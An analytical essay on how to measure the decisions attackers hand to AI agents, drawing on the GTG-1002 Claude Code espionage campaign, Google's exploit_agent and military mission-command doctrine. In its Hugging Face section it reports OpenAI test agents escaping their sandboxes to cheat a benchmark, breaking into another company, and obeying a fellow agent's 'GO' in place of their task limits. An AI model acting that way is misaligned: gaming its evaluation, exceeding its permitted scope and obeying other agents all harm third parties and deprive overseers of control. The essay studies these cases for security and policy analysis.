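# Measuring how much operational decision-making attackers delegate to AI agents

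## What it means to hand a decision to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it run commands, open files and call online services. Attackers now use agents to carry out large parts of real break-ins, and the companies that investigate often sum up the agent's part in one figure or phrase. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, cites an espionage campaign, reported in late 2025 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face wrote that an agent system had driven a break-in "end to end". Neither description shows which choices the attackers made themselves and which they left to the agent. Leaving a choice to the agent is called *delegation*, and it is harder to measure than the amount of work the agent did.

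### An agent at work

Suppose an accountant wants to know which of last year's invoices are unpaid. She types one instruction, or *prompt*, asking the agent to compare the invoices with the bank statements and list the unpaid ones by customer. A language model alone could only write text in reply. The software around the model, its *harness*, gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to keep working. To open a file, the model writes a short request in a set format, known as a *tool call*. The harness opens the file and returns the contents, and the model writes its next request. The agent reads the invoices, reads the statements, writes a small program to match the amounts, runs it, corrects it, runs it again and saves the list. An *action* is one thing that the agent or the person does, so the agent took seven actions for one prompt.

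Most of the seven involved no real choice. Once the program existed, for example, running it was the obvious thing to do. The correction did involve a choice, because some customers had paid in instalments and the agent could have listed their invoices as unpaid, left them out or asked the accountant. A *decision* is a choice of this kind, between realistic options, that changes what happens next. Before the agent started, the accountant had also decided that the list was worth having and which year to check.

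Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The researchers also had an AI model read each transcript, list the meaningful decisions and credit each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, and about eight when users made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions. The number of actions is therefore a rough indication of who made the decisions, and the decision figures themselves depend on how well the model read the transcripts.

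### The stages of an intrusion

Like a search for unpaid invoices, a break-in to a computer network consists of actions with decisions among them, though it is longer. The attackers look for a way in, such as a flaw in a public website or a leaked password, and use it to break in. The first machine they reach seldom holds what they want, so they move through the network, gathering passwords and permissions as they go. Then they take data and sell it, demand a ransom for it, or pass it to whoever ordered the job.

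Boboila and colleagues report that attackers take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they break into to a second, and that the fastest on record took 27 seconds. Attackers who want to move that fast have a reason not to approve every command. But the decisions in an intrusion range from why and whom to attack, through whether to take a step that is hard to undo, down to the route and the exact command, and attackers may not want to delegate all of them.

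### Automation, capability and delegation

Reports on AI attacks tend to run together three things that can vary separately.

Attackers relied on *automation*, in which a script does what its author told it to do, long before AI agents existed. A computer worm can copy itself to thousands of machines without its author's involvement, but the author has delegated nothing of interest because he fixed the rules for every case in advance. The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, made this distinction in its study of autonomy. As quoted by C4ISRNET (2016), the board said autonomy results from "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity" that acts within set boundaries, and classed systems that follow rigid rules as merely automated. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, applied the same distinction to hacking tools. A traditional scanner crawls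 a website and flags whatever matches its list of known flaws, while an agent can pick out the parts of the site that look promising, try something and change course when it fails.

Delegation is what a human has actually left to an agent, as distinct from capability, which is what the agent could do if left alone. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, defines delegation as the transfer of "task execution authority". In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) require more than dividing a job into parts. The person who delegates must also assign authority and responsibility, and someone must answer for the outcome. The requirement of responsibility doesn't fit attackers, because a criminal cannot hold software to account for a mistake and does not want to answer for the outcome himself. The transfer of authority still applies,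 because a human gives the agent a decision he could have kept.

Delegation can be partial. Tomašev and colleagues note that a request may be broad or detailed, and that the person who makes it may watch the work continuously, at intervals or only when something happens. A product described as autonomous may also leave some decisions to people. Mayoral-Vilches discusses XBOW, an AI system that topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where hackers report flaws to companies. XBOW's makers advertised it as needing no human input, but their security team reviewed every report before it went out. They had delegated the search for flaws but not the decision to submit reports. Mayoral-Vilches concluded in 2025 that fully autonomous hacking was still only an aspiration. The Hugging Face break-in has since made that judgement out of date, but his question about XBOW, which decisions people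 still make, applies to any attack.

### Why a capability test cannot measure delegation

A capability test gives an agent a task and records whether it succeeds. The tester has already chosen the goal and the target, and there is usually no human operator who might want to make some of the remaining decisions. The test therefore measures how well the agent handles the decisions the tester left to it, but cannot show which decisions an attacker would delegate.

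In practice, people often delegate less to an agent than it could handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the company's usage data with a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. In Claude Code, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds between a human instruction and its next stop, and for about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile. The comparison is loose because METR's figure is how long a human would need and Anthropic's is how long the agent ran. The study's comparison of new and experienced users of the same product is better evidence. People with fewer than 50 sessions let every action be approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than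 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns against 5 percent for new users, so they had given up approving each step but kept the power to stop the work.

An agent's capability does not limit how much an attacker can delegate to it, since a careless attacker can leave a decision to an agent that will make it badly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice because a developer can make a strong agent check in at regular intervals or let a weak one work unsupervised on a simple task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise grades what an agent can do separately from what its owners allow, and the first grade informs the second but does not determine it. Most evaluations of agents' autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field.

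### The Hugging Face incident

One case shows how widely autonomy and delegation can diverge. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had caught an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole campaign to "an autonomous AI agent system" and mentions a log of more than 17,000 events. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. It referred to an "attacker" who might have tricked a commercial model into helping or used a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) interpreted the news as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations.

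Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in software to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without general internet access. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks got out of the sandboxes, exchanged notes on an improvised message board, and inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers. Then they broke in to look for them. Hugging Face's engineers reached the same explanation from logs they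 had recovered. In their later timeline, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they cover about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and describe the intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

OpenAI's staff chose the benchmark and its tasks, and delegated to the agents the work of finding out how to exploit the software in those tasks. But no human chose Hugging Face as a target or decided that breaking into another company was an acceptable way to pass a test. OpenAI writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed", and its technical report describes them as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tasks. The agents also departed from the goal they were given. Most already had the right flag, which was easy to get by cheating, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they found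 it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's grader did not make.

The agents gave each other orders during the intrusion, which makes it look more like a human operation than it was. At one point an agent stopped because its task did not cover outside systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued, noting in its written reasoning that authorization had arrived. Tomašev and colleagues count a hand-off from one AI agent to another as delegation, and by that definition the agents delegated often on the board. But no attacker was at the top of the chain, and the "GO" came from software that had no authority to give it.

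OpenAI's staff missed warnings, but this is better described as poor supervision than as delegating the attack. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, and on 27 June on-call staff traced suspicious scanning to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run could continue. A person can delegate only a decision that he knows is there to take, and neither warning, as OpenAI describes it, concerned an attack on another company. OpenAI may still be to blame, even though nobody ordered the break-in. In TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner of the security firm Trend Micro argues that OpenAI remains accountable for building such a system, testing it with looser constraints and failing to contain it.

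Autonomy in this case was about as high as it can be, but there was no attacker to delegate decisions. Boboila and colleagues still treat the incident and the 2025 espionage campaign as two signs of one trend. That is reasonable for their purpose, because a defender has to cope with the same speed whoever is behind it. But only the espionage campaign is evidence of how much attackers entrust to agents.

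### Who wants the measure

Investigators need to know who decided because much of criminal law depends on intent. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police before it learned whose agents were responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* left open whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" at OpenAI. The security writer Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and compared the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control. A log that shows agents carrying out every step cannot establish intent, because it would look much the same if a criminal had picked the victim and left the rest to the agents.

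How much attackers delegate affects what developers' safeguards need to monitor. A safeguard can look for signs of an attack in the opening instruction if attackers choose the victim and leave the rest to the agent, but it has to monitor the agent's actions if they leave the choice of victim to the agent as well. The software around the model also affects its behavior. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions of its public ChatGPT product, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

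Autonomy already appears in legislation. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), refers to systems with "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". That wording fits both the Hugging Face agents and a criminal's agents. Legislators who want to punish people for setting agents on a victim, and to regulate laboratories for losing control of theirs, need a measure that distinguishes the two cases.

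People who try to measure how much attackers delegate to AI agents disagree about what to count. Some report the agent's share of all the work in an operation. Others count command decisions, because they think a few human choices can matter more than thousands of machine actions. A third group assigns each attack a level, on a scale like the one engineers use for self-driving cars.

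## The view that the share of work is the right measure

An agent's *work share* is the percentage of an operation's actions that the agent takes. If an agent takes 90 actions during a break-in and the attacker takes 10, the work share is 90 percent. The best-known figure is the "80 to 90 percent" that Anthropic published for the 2025 espionage campaign.

### The case for counting work

An investigator can count actions without knowing what anyone was thinking. The harness usually logs each tool call, and the company that runs the model sees every request and when it arrived. Two investigators with the same log should agree on how many commands it contains. Decisions are harder to identify. Anthropic's count of decisions in coding sessions relied on a model's judgement, and a different reader could have reached different totals.

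Attacks also tend to run faster when agents do more of the work. A person who approves each command limits an attack to their reading speed, so in a much faster attack, most commands must have run without a person's approval. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, predicts that criminals will "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". He was referring to a case in which agents planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in under six hours, which was all the time defenders had to react, regardless of who had picked the victims.

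The share of work also matters because it affects how many organisations a small group can attack. That number used to depend on how many skilled people the group had, but an agent that does most of the work loosens that limit. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn't* summarises an investigation by the security firm SOCRadar into a low-skilled criminal who typed 1,801 orders to an agent over nine days in November 2026 and attacked more than 50 targets. He was still actively involved, giving about 200 orders a day, but he averaged no more than about 36 for each target. Each order replaced work that he would otherwise have had to do himself or pay somebody else to do.

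### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing it, banning accounts and warning the organisations affected. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful.

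The group had first built a program that ran many copies of Claude Code and connected them to hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to other software. An operator began by entering a target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, often while other copies mapped other targets, and looked for weaknesses it could use. Once inside a network, it collected passwords, worked out which systems each one opened, searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence. It also kept notes so that operators could resume after a break or hand over to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

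In a shorter announcement of the findings, Anthropic put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The company did not number them, but its report describes these:

- which organisation to attack
- whether to go from studying the target to breaking in
- whether to use stolen passwords to move further into the network
- whether to enter particularly sensitive systems
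- which data to take and what to keep

The report also gives times for two stretches of work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to break in, while a human spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours working in a database, while a human spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

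In the database example, the human came in only at the end, after Claude had created an account through which the group could return later and had downloaded the results. The decision to create the account mattered because defenders might find it. Unless the operators had ordered it in advance, they had left that decision to the agent.

### Where the 80 to 90 percent came from

Anthropic inferred the percentage from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It could see only how the group used Claude, not what the operators did outside it.

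At its peak, the group's system made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The announcement first gave the rate as thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day.) Nobody can read and approve requests that quickly, so the rate is good evidence that a human wasn't choosing each command. But a simple script can work just as fast, so the rate doesn't show whether an agent chose a command or a prewritten rule produced it. The peak rate also reveals little about the quieter hours, when the system may have been waiting for someone's approval.

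Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic reads as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material itself and not explaining it to a human reader. That is plausible, but a person can use a one-page summary to decide what to steal, so a small amount of output does not rule out close human control.

The group's working hours suggest more human involvement than the percentage does. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says the hackers mostly worked "9am to 6pm like a standard bureaucrat", took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein mentioned this schedule as a clue to their location, but it is also a clue to how much they delegated, because a system that could run without its operators would not have needed to stop at six.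 Perhaps the work halted at each approval point until someone returned, or perhaps the group did not want to leave the agents unwatched.

It is also unclear what the 80 to 90 percent is a percentage of. In the report, it refers to "tactical work", with humans contributing 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", while in the announcement it refers to the whole campaign. Tactical work excludes strategy by definition, so if the figure measures only tactical work, the humans could have made every strategic decision without changing it.

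The numbers that Anthropic and Klein have given allow several calculations, with very different results:

| Basis of the calculation | Agent's share |
|---|---|
| Time spent in the two examples | 86 to 99 percent |
| At least 2,000 requests at the peak, against six human decisions for each of 30 targets | at least 92 percent |
| Labour, if one or two operators did what Klein thinks would have taken about ten people | 80 to 90 percent |
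| The four to six critical decisions in each campaign | 0 percent |

Only the labour estimate matches the published range, and Anthropic does not say it calculated the range that way. The last row is necessarily zero because Anthropic singled out those decisions for having been made by humans. Still, the same campaign can score anywhere from 0 to 99 percent depending on what an analyst counts.

A high work share is also ordinary. Claude Code users get about ten actions from each prompt. If each prompt counts as one human action, the agent's work share is ten in eleven, or 91 percent, yet the users still make about 70 percent of the planning decisions. By this measure, GTG-1002 delegated no more to Claude than a typical programmer does.

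### What outside researchers doubted

Several security researchers objected that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its claims. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other organisations can use to recognise the same intruder. Dan Tentler asked for logs that would verify the campaign, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Daniel Card dismissed the report as a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

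Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. This answers the complaint that defenders got nothing they could use. But the indicators don't help anyone check the percentage, because a network address can show that an intrusion happened but not whether a person or the AI chose its steps. To check that, outsiders would need something like the prompts and commands that investigators recovered after a breach of Mexican government systems.

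Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks the AI had sped up and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. Beaumont had also described the techniques as "off-the-shelf". Anthropic agrees that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers. When Claude starts a scanner that checks a thousand machines, an analyst could count one action by Claude or a thousand, though Claude chose only to start the scan.

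The framework raises the same difficulty. In one passage, Anthropic describes Claude as breaking the attack into tasks and handing them to other copies of Claude. In another, Claude carries out technical steps inside a larger automated system, whose own logic tracks the attack and moves it from one phase to the next. If the second description is more accurate, some of the "AI" share belongs to rules that the hackers wrote beforehand, which is automation rather than delegation. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, leans toward this reading in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She found the 90 percent figure hard to accept, saw "advanced automation" under human direction, and thought that existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies.

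Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They also make the work share a less reliable measure, because useless actions raise it. Suppose an agent takes 80 useful actions and its operator takes 20, so the agent's share is 80 percent. If the agent also makes 100 login attempts with invented passwords, its share rises to 90 percent, although the operator has delegated nothing more.

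Klein himself supplied the best argument that the figure leaves out human work. "The hardest part of this entire system was building this framework," he told CyberScoop, and people did it. Whether that labour matters to the percentage depends on how many organisations the group attacked. Let *F* be the hours people spend once on building the framework, *h* the hours they spend on each target, *a* the hours the agent works on each target, and *n* the number of targets. Then

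work share = *na* / (*na* + *nh* + *F*)

In an invented but not unrealistic example, humans spend 300 hours on building and half an hour on each target, while agents spend ten hours on each target. The agents' share of the work is then 3 percent for one target, 49 percent for 30 and 93 percent for 1,000, although the humans make the same decisions about each target in all three cases. A supporter of work share could answer that the measure should rise, since the same amount of human effort reaches more victims. The rise does reflect greater reach, but this makes work share a poor guide to delegation.

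Not all the outside experts were dismissive. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but thought people who focused on that were missing the point, because the AI had largely coordinated them by itself. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University suspected exaggeration but was still worried, because off-the-shelf AI tools make espionage easier for more groups. Klein's claims were more modest than the headlines. He called the campaign the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen but said it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", because a human reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude began testing them.

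The critics have the stronger case about what the percentage measures, because Anthropic published a range without saying clearly what it was a percentage of, and based it on logs that cover only one side of the operation. Their objections don't show that the campaign didn't happen or that Claude did little of the work.

### Google's exploit_agent

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence by an international group of experts, found no report of an AI system carrying out an attack from end to end. In September, Google's threat analysts had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used on real targets either. Their next quarterly report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, made both findings out of date. It describes a system they named exploit_agent, which they found on a server its owners had left exposed to the internet.

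The exploit_agent system takes advantage of software updates. When a developer publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new to learn what was wrong, and computers without the fix remain open to attack. This comparison used to be slow work for specialists. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the security risks of AI models, notes that the WannaCry malware of 2017 struck 59 days after the relevant fix came out, and that 16 of 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis took attackers a month or more to exploit. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that exploit_agent continuously watches popular web applications, identifies the likely flaw behind each fix, drafts an attack and launches it automatically. It uses several AI models, some running on the attackers' own machines.

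Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe this is the first attack that AI has run end to end, without needing a person's approval at any stage. In the statement Otto quotes, however, Google says only that attackers managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", the stages up to and including the break-in. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells (small programs that let an intruder control a website remotely). Neither Otto nor Riley reports whether an agent or a person ran those scripts.

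Even if nobody touched the system once it was running, people had already made several decisions about it. They had assembled it, chosen the models and supplied the access keys, which a Russian comment in the configuration file tells the user to enter "right here, not in the chat". They had also decided to target recently fixed flaws, which largely limited the possible victims to organisations that run popular web applications and are slow to update them. One script removed web shells left by rival attackers, so someone apparently wanted sole control of the victims' sites.

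It is less certain who set the scope. From the victims' data, Google's analysts inferred that the operator was particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Such a narrow range of victims suggests a human preference, since an agent free to attack any site with an unfixed flaw would probably have found victims in many countries and industries. If so, the attackers chose the kind of target and left the choice of individual websites to the system. A list of victims alone cannot prove this, and the operators' initial instructions to the system would be much better evidence.

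Two further points limit what the case can show. Matthews's *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the attackers had broken into. Google also has a commercial interest, as Anthropic did when Card accused it of marketing, and its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the findings together with the company's own AI defence product. The stolen data on the server is still good evidence that the attackers had real victims.

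Other attackers in the same report delegated less. Riley describes one who used an open-source system called CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace industry, and another who scanned organisations across Asia with a platform based on the tool PentAGI. Google treats both as automating separate steps of an attack. Unattended systems leave conspicuous traces, so attackers who want to stay hidden have a reason to keep some control.

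### What work share can and cannot distinguish

Work share is most useful as a measure of labour. It shows roughly how many people an attacker can do without, and it can reveal a trend if the same investigators count in the same way each time. Klein's account of 2025 describes such a trend. In March, criminals were copying and pasting text from a chatbot. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts, and by September GTG-1002 had Claude running most of an intrusion. This trend is what matters to a defender deciding how fast to install updates. After flaws in the print-management software PaperCut became public in August 2026, security researchers built working attacks within a day with help from language models.

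Even as a measure of labour, the share of work needs some record of results. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed attacks on two newly fixed flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, appeared within days in October 2026. Most did not work, and AI probably produced most of them. An analyst who counted only output would have concluded that attackers' capacity had increased hugely.

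The share of work doesn't distinguish between cases at the top of the scale. Once it is running, exploit_agent does close to 100 percent of the work. So does a computer worm, and so did OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in. But exploit_agent's operators wanted break-ins and built a system to carry them out, while OpenAI's engineers did neither.

Work share also doesn't weight decisions by how much depends on them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when that company was likely to catch them. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. This is guesswork, but if she is right, humans made the choice that shaped the whole GTG-1002 campaign, and that choice would barely affect a count of actions.

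## The view that command decisions count most, and the military doctrine behind it

A general takes almost none of the actions in a battle, and he may not even write his own orders. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British and Indian troops in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name, and that he wrote only the paragraph in each that stated what he meant to achieve. He called that paragraph "the one overriding expression of will" behind everything his army did. The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), quotes his account. Counting actions would attribute all the work to Slim's soldiers, even though he commanded them.

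People who think command decisions count most liken attackers who use AI agents to military commanders. The agent may run thousands of commands, but the few decisions the attackers keep for themselves can matter more than all of those commands combined.

### Why a few decisions could outweigh thousands

The main argument for this view is that some choices determine which other choices come up. For example, if an attacker picks a hospital instead of a bank, almost everything the agent does afterwards changes, whereas the agent's choice of command for listing files usually affects nothing else.

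The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) gives an extreme example from 11 September 2001, when Marshall Webb, then a lieutenant colonel, was on the US east coast with seven military helicopters. His superiors sent him to a base in New Jersey, and for the next seven days his orders amounted to "go help Americans". His crews flew almost non-stop to support rescue and medical teams at the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, without asking headquarters for further guidance. They were extremely autonomous if measured by actions per prompt, but his superiors had set the purpose of every flight.

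People who reserve a decision for themselves can also stop the work. GTG-1002's operators had to approve each break-in, so they could have ended the attack on any target by refusing, no matter how much of the preparation Claude had done.

The argument is weaker when small decisions settle the outcome. In Linebacker II, the American bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, Strategic Air Command planned most of the B-52 missions from its headquarters in Nebraska. It sent bombers to Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude on successive attacks, and told crews how steeply to bank after releasing their bombs. The crews knew that these instructions, even one as minor as the angle of a turn, contributed to losses, but headquarters ignored their advice. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 bombers. Similarly, an agent could expose a whole intrusion by running a poorly chosen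 command. Command decisions are therefore the best evidence of who directed an attack, but they are less useful for explaining why it succeeded or failed.

### Mission command

In military doctrine, *mission command* means setting the purpose of an operation and leaving the means to subordinates. It goes back to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. Moltke thought that no plan held with any certainty beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to the officers on the spot. He warned that a commander who kept intervening would take on other people's work until he could no longer do all of it. The U.S. Army gives much the same reason today, saying that no one person knows enough to make every important decision in combat or could keep up with them all.

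The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996) describes two ways a commander can deal with uncertainty. The first is to try to remove it by gathering a great deal of information and issuing explicit orders that subordinates follow strictly. Because information has to travel up the chain of command and orders back down, the force reacts slowly and struggles when communications fail. The second is to tell subordinates the purpose of an operation and let them decide how to achieve it, so that the force can work with less certainty. The Marines prefer the second approach for the overall conduct of operations, but accept detailed control for some procedural and technical tasks.

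Mission command depends on the *commander's intent*, a statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at its end. Subordinates who know the intent can act without further orders when the plan no longer works, but it also limits what they may do on their own initiative. The Army wants the statement to be no longer than a brief paragraph and clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember.

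The Marines divide every mission into a task and an intent, and rank the intent higher because events can make the task pointless. In a story at the start of their manual, a captain learns that an enemy column is advancing through terrain his superiors had judged impassable. His assigned objectives no longer make sense, but the aim of finding and destroying the main enemy force still does. He works out a new plan and calls his battalion commander to propose it.

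A *mission order* states the result subordinates must achieve but not the method, while a detailed order prescribes both. In 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left him "free to execute it in your own way", but asked to see his plan.

The U.S. Air Force describes a fuller case from the 1991 Gulf War. Headquarters gave an American wing in Turkey, under Brigadier General Lee Downer, three tasks: attack the air bases of northern Iraq, tie down Iraqi ground forces near the Turkish border, and attack nuclear, biological and chemical facilities in the north. These tasks set the purpose and the kinds of target, but Downer decided how to carry them out. His wing flew 50 to 60 combat sorties a day. Headquarters kept authority over his plans and occasionally ordered a particular mission.

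The Army also encourages subordinates to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. The US Navy calls such an arrangement *command by negation*. Experienced Claude Code users work in a similar way, approving fewer individual actions than new users but interrupting more often. Command by negation makes delegation harder to measure, because a commander who considers a proposal and allows it says nothing, just like one who was not paying attention.

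### When commanders loosen or tighten control

Even enthusiasts for mission command do not delegate everything. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) describes a spectrum from mission command to "prescriptive command", which uses detailed orders, and notes that no commander works entirely at either end. Its example is Lieutenant General John Monash, who planned the 1918 Australian attack on the French village of Hamel, which took its objectives in 93 minutes. Monash wanted to lead with tanks, but he let his subordinates choose an infantry attack behind a moving artillery barrage. He thought either plan could work and expected them to fight better for one they had chosen. Once the battle began, he insisted that everyone keep to the plan, because infantry, tanks, guns and aircraft had to act together.

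The American and Australian manuals broadly agree about what should move a commander along the spectrum:

| Condition | Reasons for looser control | Reasons for tighter control |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | It changes quickly, or contact is unreliable | Many units must act in close coordination |
| Subordinates | They are competent, trusted and well informed | They lack skill, experience or information |
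| Cost of a mistake | The commander can accept it | It could do strategic harm or waste scarce resources |

These conditions give attackers a reason to control agents loosely, because an intrusion can change within seconds, but also a reason to control them tightly, because agents make mistakes that an experienced hacker would not. For example, Claude reported passwords that did not work.

The number of victims matters too. The U.S. Marine Corps estimates that one person can effectively command between three and seven subordinates, and that commanders who supervise in detail generally manage fewer. An operator faces a similar limit. If the work on each target brings him *d* decisions an hour, and each decision takes him *m* minutes, the largest number of targets he can handle at once is

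*n* = 60 / (*d* × *m*)

Suppose each target requires ten decisions an hour, and each decision takes an attacker two minutes. He can handle three targets at once. If he delegates nine of the ten decisions to an AI agent, he can handle 30. These figures are invented, but they show why an attacker who wants many victims at once has to delegate decisions or recruit more people.

The armed forces that recommend delegation most strongly are wary of it in offensive cyber operations, the military activity that most resembles an AI-run intrusion. The Australian Defence Force considers these operations so complex and risky that they usually need a more prescriptive approach. The Air Force lists some of them, along with nuclear operations, among the missions poorly suited to decentralised execution. Some of the reasons for this caution, such as protecting foreign policy and avoiding an accidental war,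 don't apply to criminals. A state espionage group has more to lose, and by this reasoning should keep more decisions in human hands than a criminal gang with the same tools.

### Responsibility stays with the commander

The U.S. Army tells its officers, "While commanders can delegate authority, they cannot delegate responsibility." Subordinates answer to the commander for how they use their authority, and the commander answers for what they do with it. The Air Force has the same rule. The Australian rule is worded a little differently, and lets commanders delegate responsibility for the tasks within a mission but not overall responsibility.

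Australian criminal law backs this up. Commanders can be criminally responsible for a subordinate's breach of the laws of war if they either knew about it or were reckless as to whether it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all reasonable measures to prevent or report it.

Under such a rule, an attacker who lets an agent choose the victims is no less responsible for the harm than one who picks them himself, even though he has delegated more. The legal reasoning does not apply directly to hackers who use AI agents, because a commander's liability rests on lawful authority over other people, and a hacker has no such authority over software. A court would need another basis for liability, such as the attacker's own intent or recklessness. The moral principle applies more easily, since a person who starts an attack is still to blame when he lets an agent decide how it goes.

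Being held responsible can also affect how much people delegate. The U.S. Air Force warns that commanders who expect to be blamed for things beyond their control will protect themselves by withholding authority. Attackers who fear arrest might likewise withhold authority from AI agents, while those who feel safe from the police have less reason to supervise them.

### Decision points and changes of plan

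Officers planning an operation try to identify in advance the moments when the commander will have to choose, called *decision points*, and they record what to look for and what to do at each one. The U.S. Army's *ADRP 5-0*, a 2012 manual that the Army has since replaced, distinguishes *execution decisions*, which carry out options already in the plan, such as moving to the next phase, from *adjustment decisions*, which change the plan in response to an unexpected threat or opportunity. Commanders may let deputies or staff officers make execution decisions, but they normally keep the authority to approve adjustments.

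By this standard, some of the human decisions in the GTG-1002 campaign are weaker evidence of control than they look. The approvals to break in and to take data seem to have come at planned points between phases. That would make them execution decisions, which are the easiest for a commander to delegate. Anthropic's account gives less detail about who decided what to do when the plan failed.

Suppose an attacker sends an agent to steal designs from a manufacturer, and it finds the payroll but no designs. If the agent stops and asks what to do, the attacker still controls the plan, even if he rarely appears in the log. If it decides on its own to take the payroll, it has changed the operation's goal. That one choice is better evidence of delegation than a dozen approvals at planned points. OpenAI's agents made this kind of change when they turned from their benchmark tasks to Hugging Face's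 systems.

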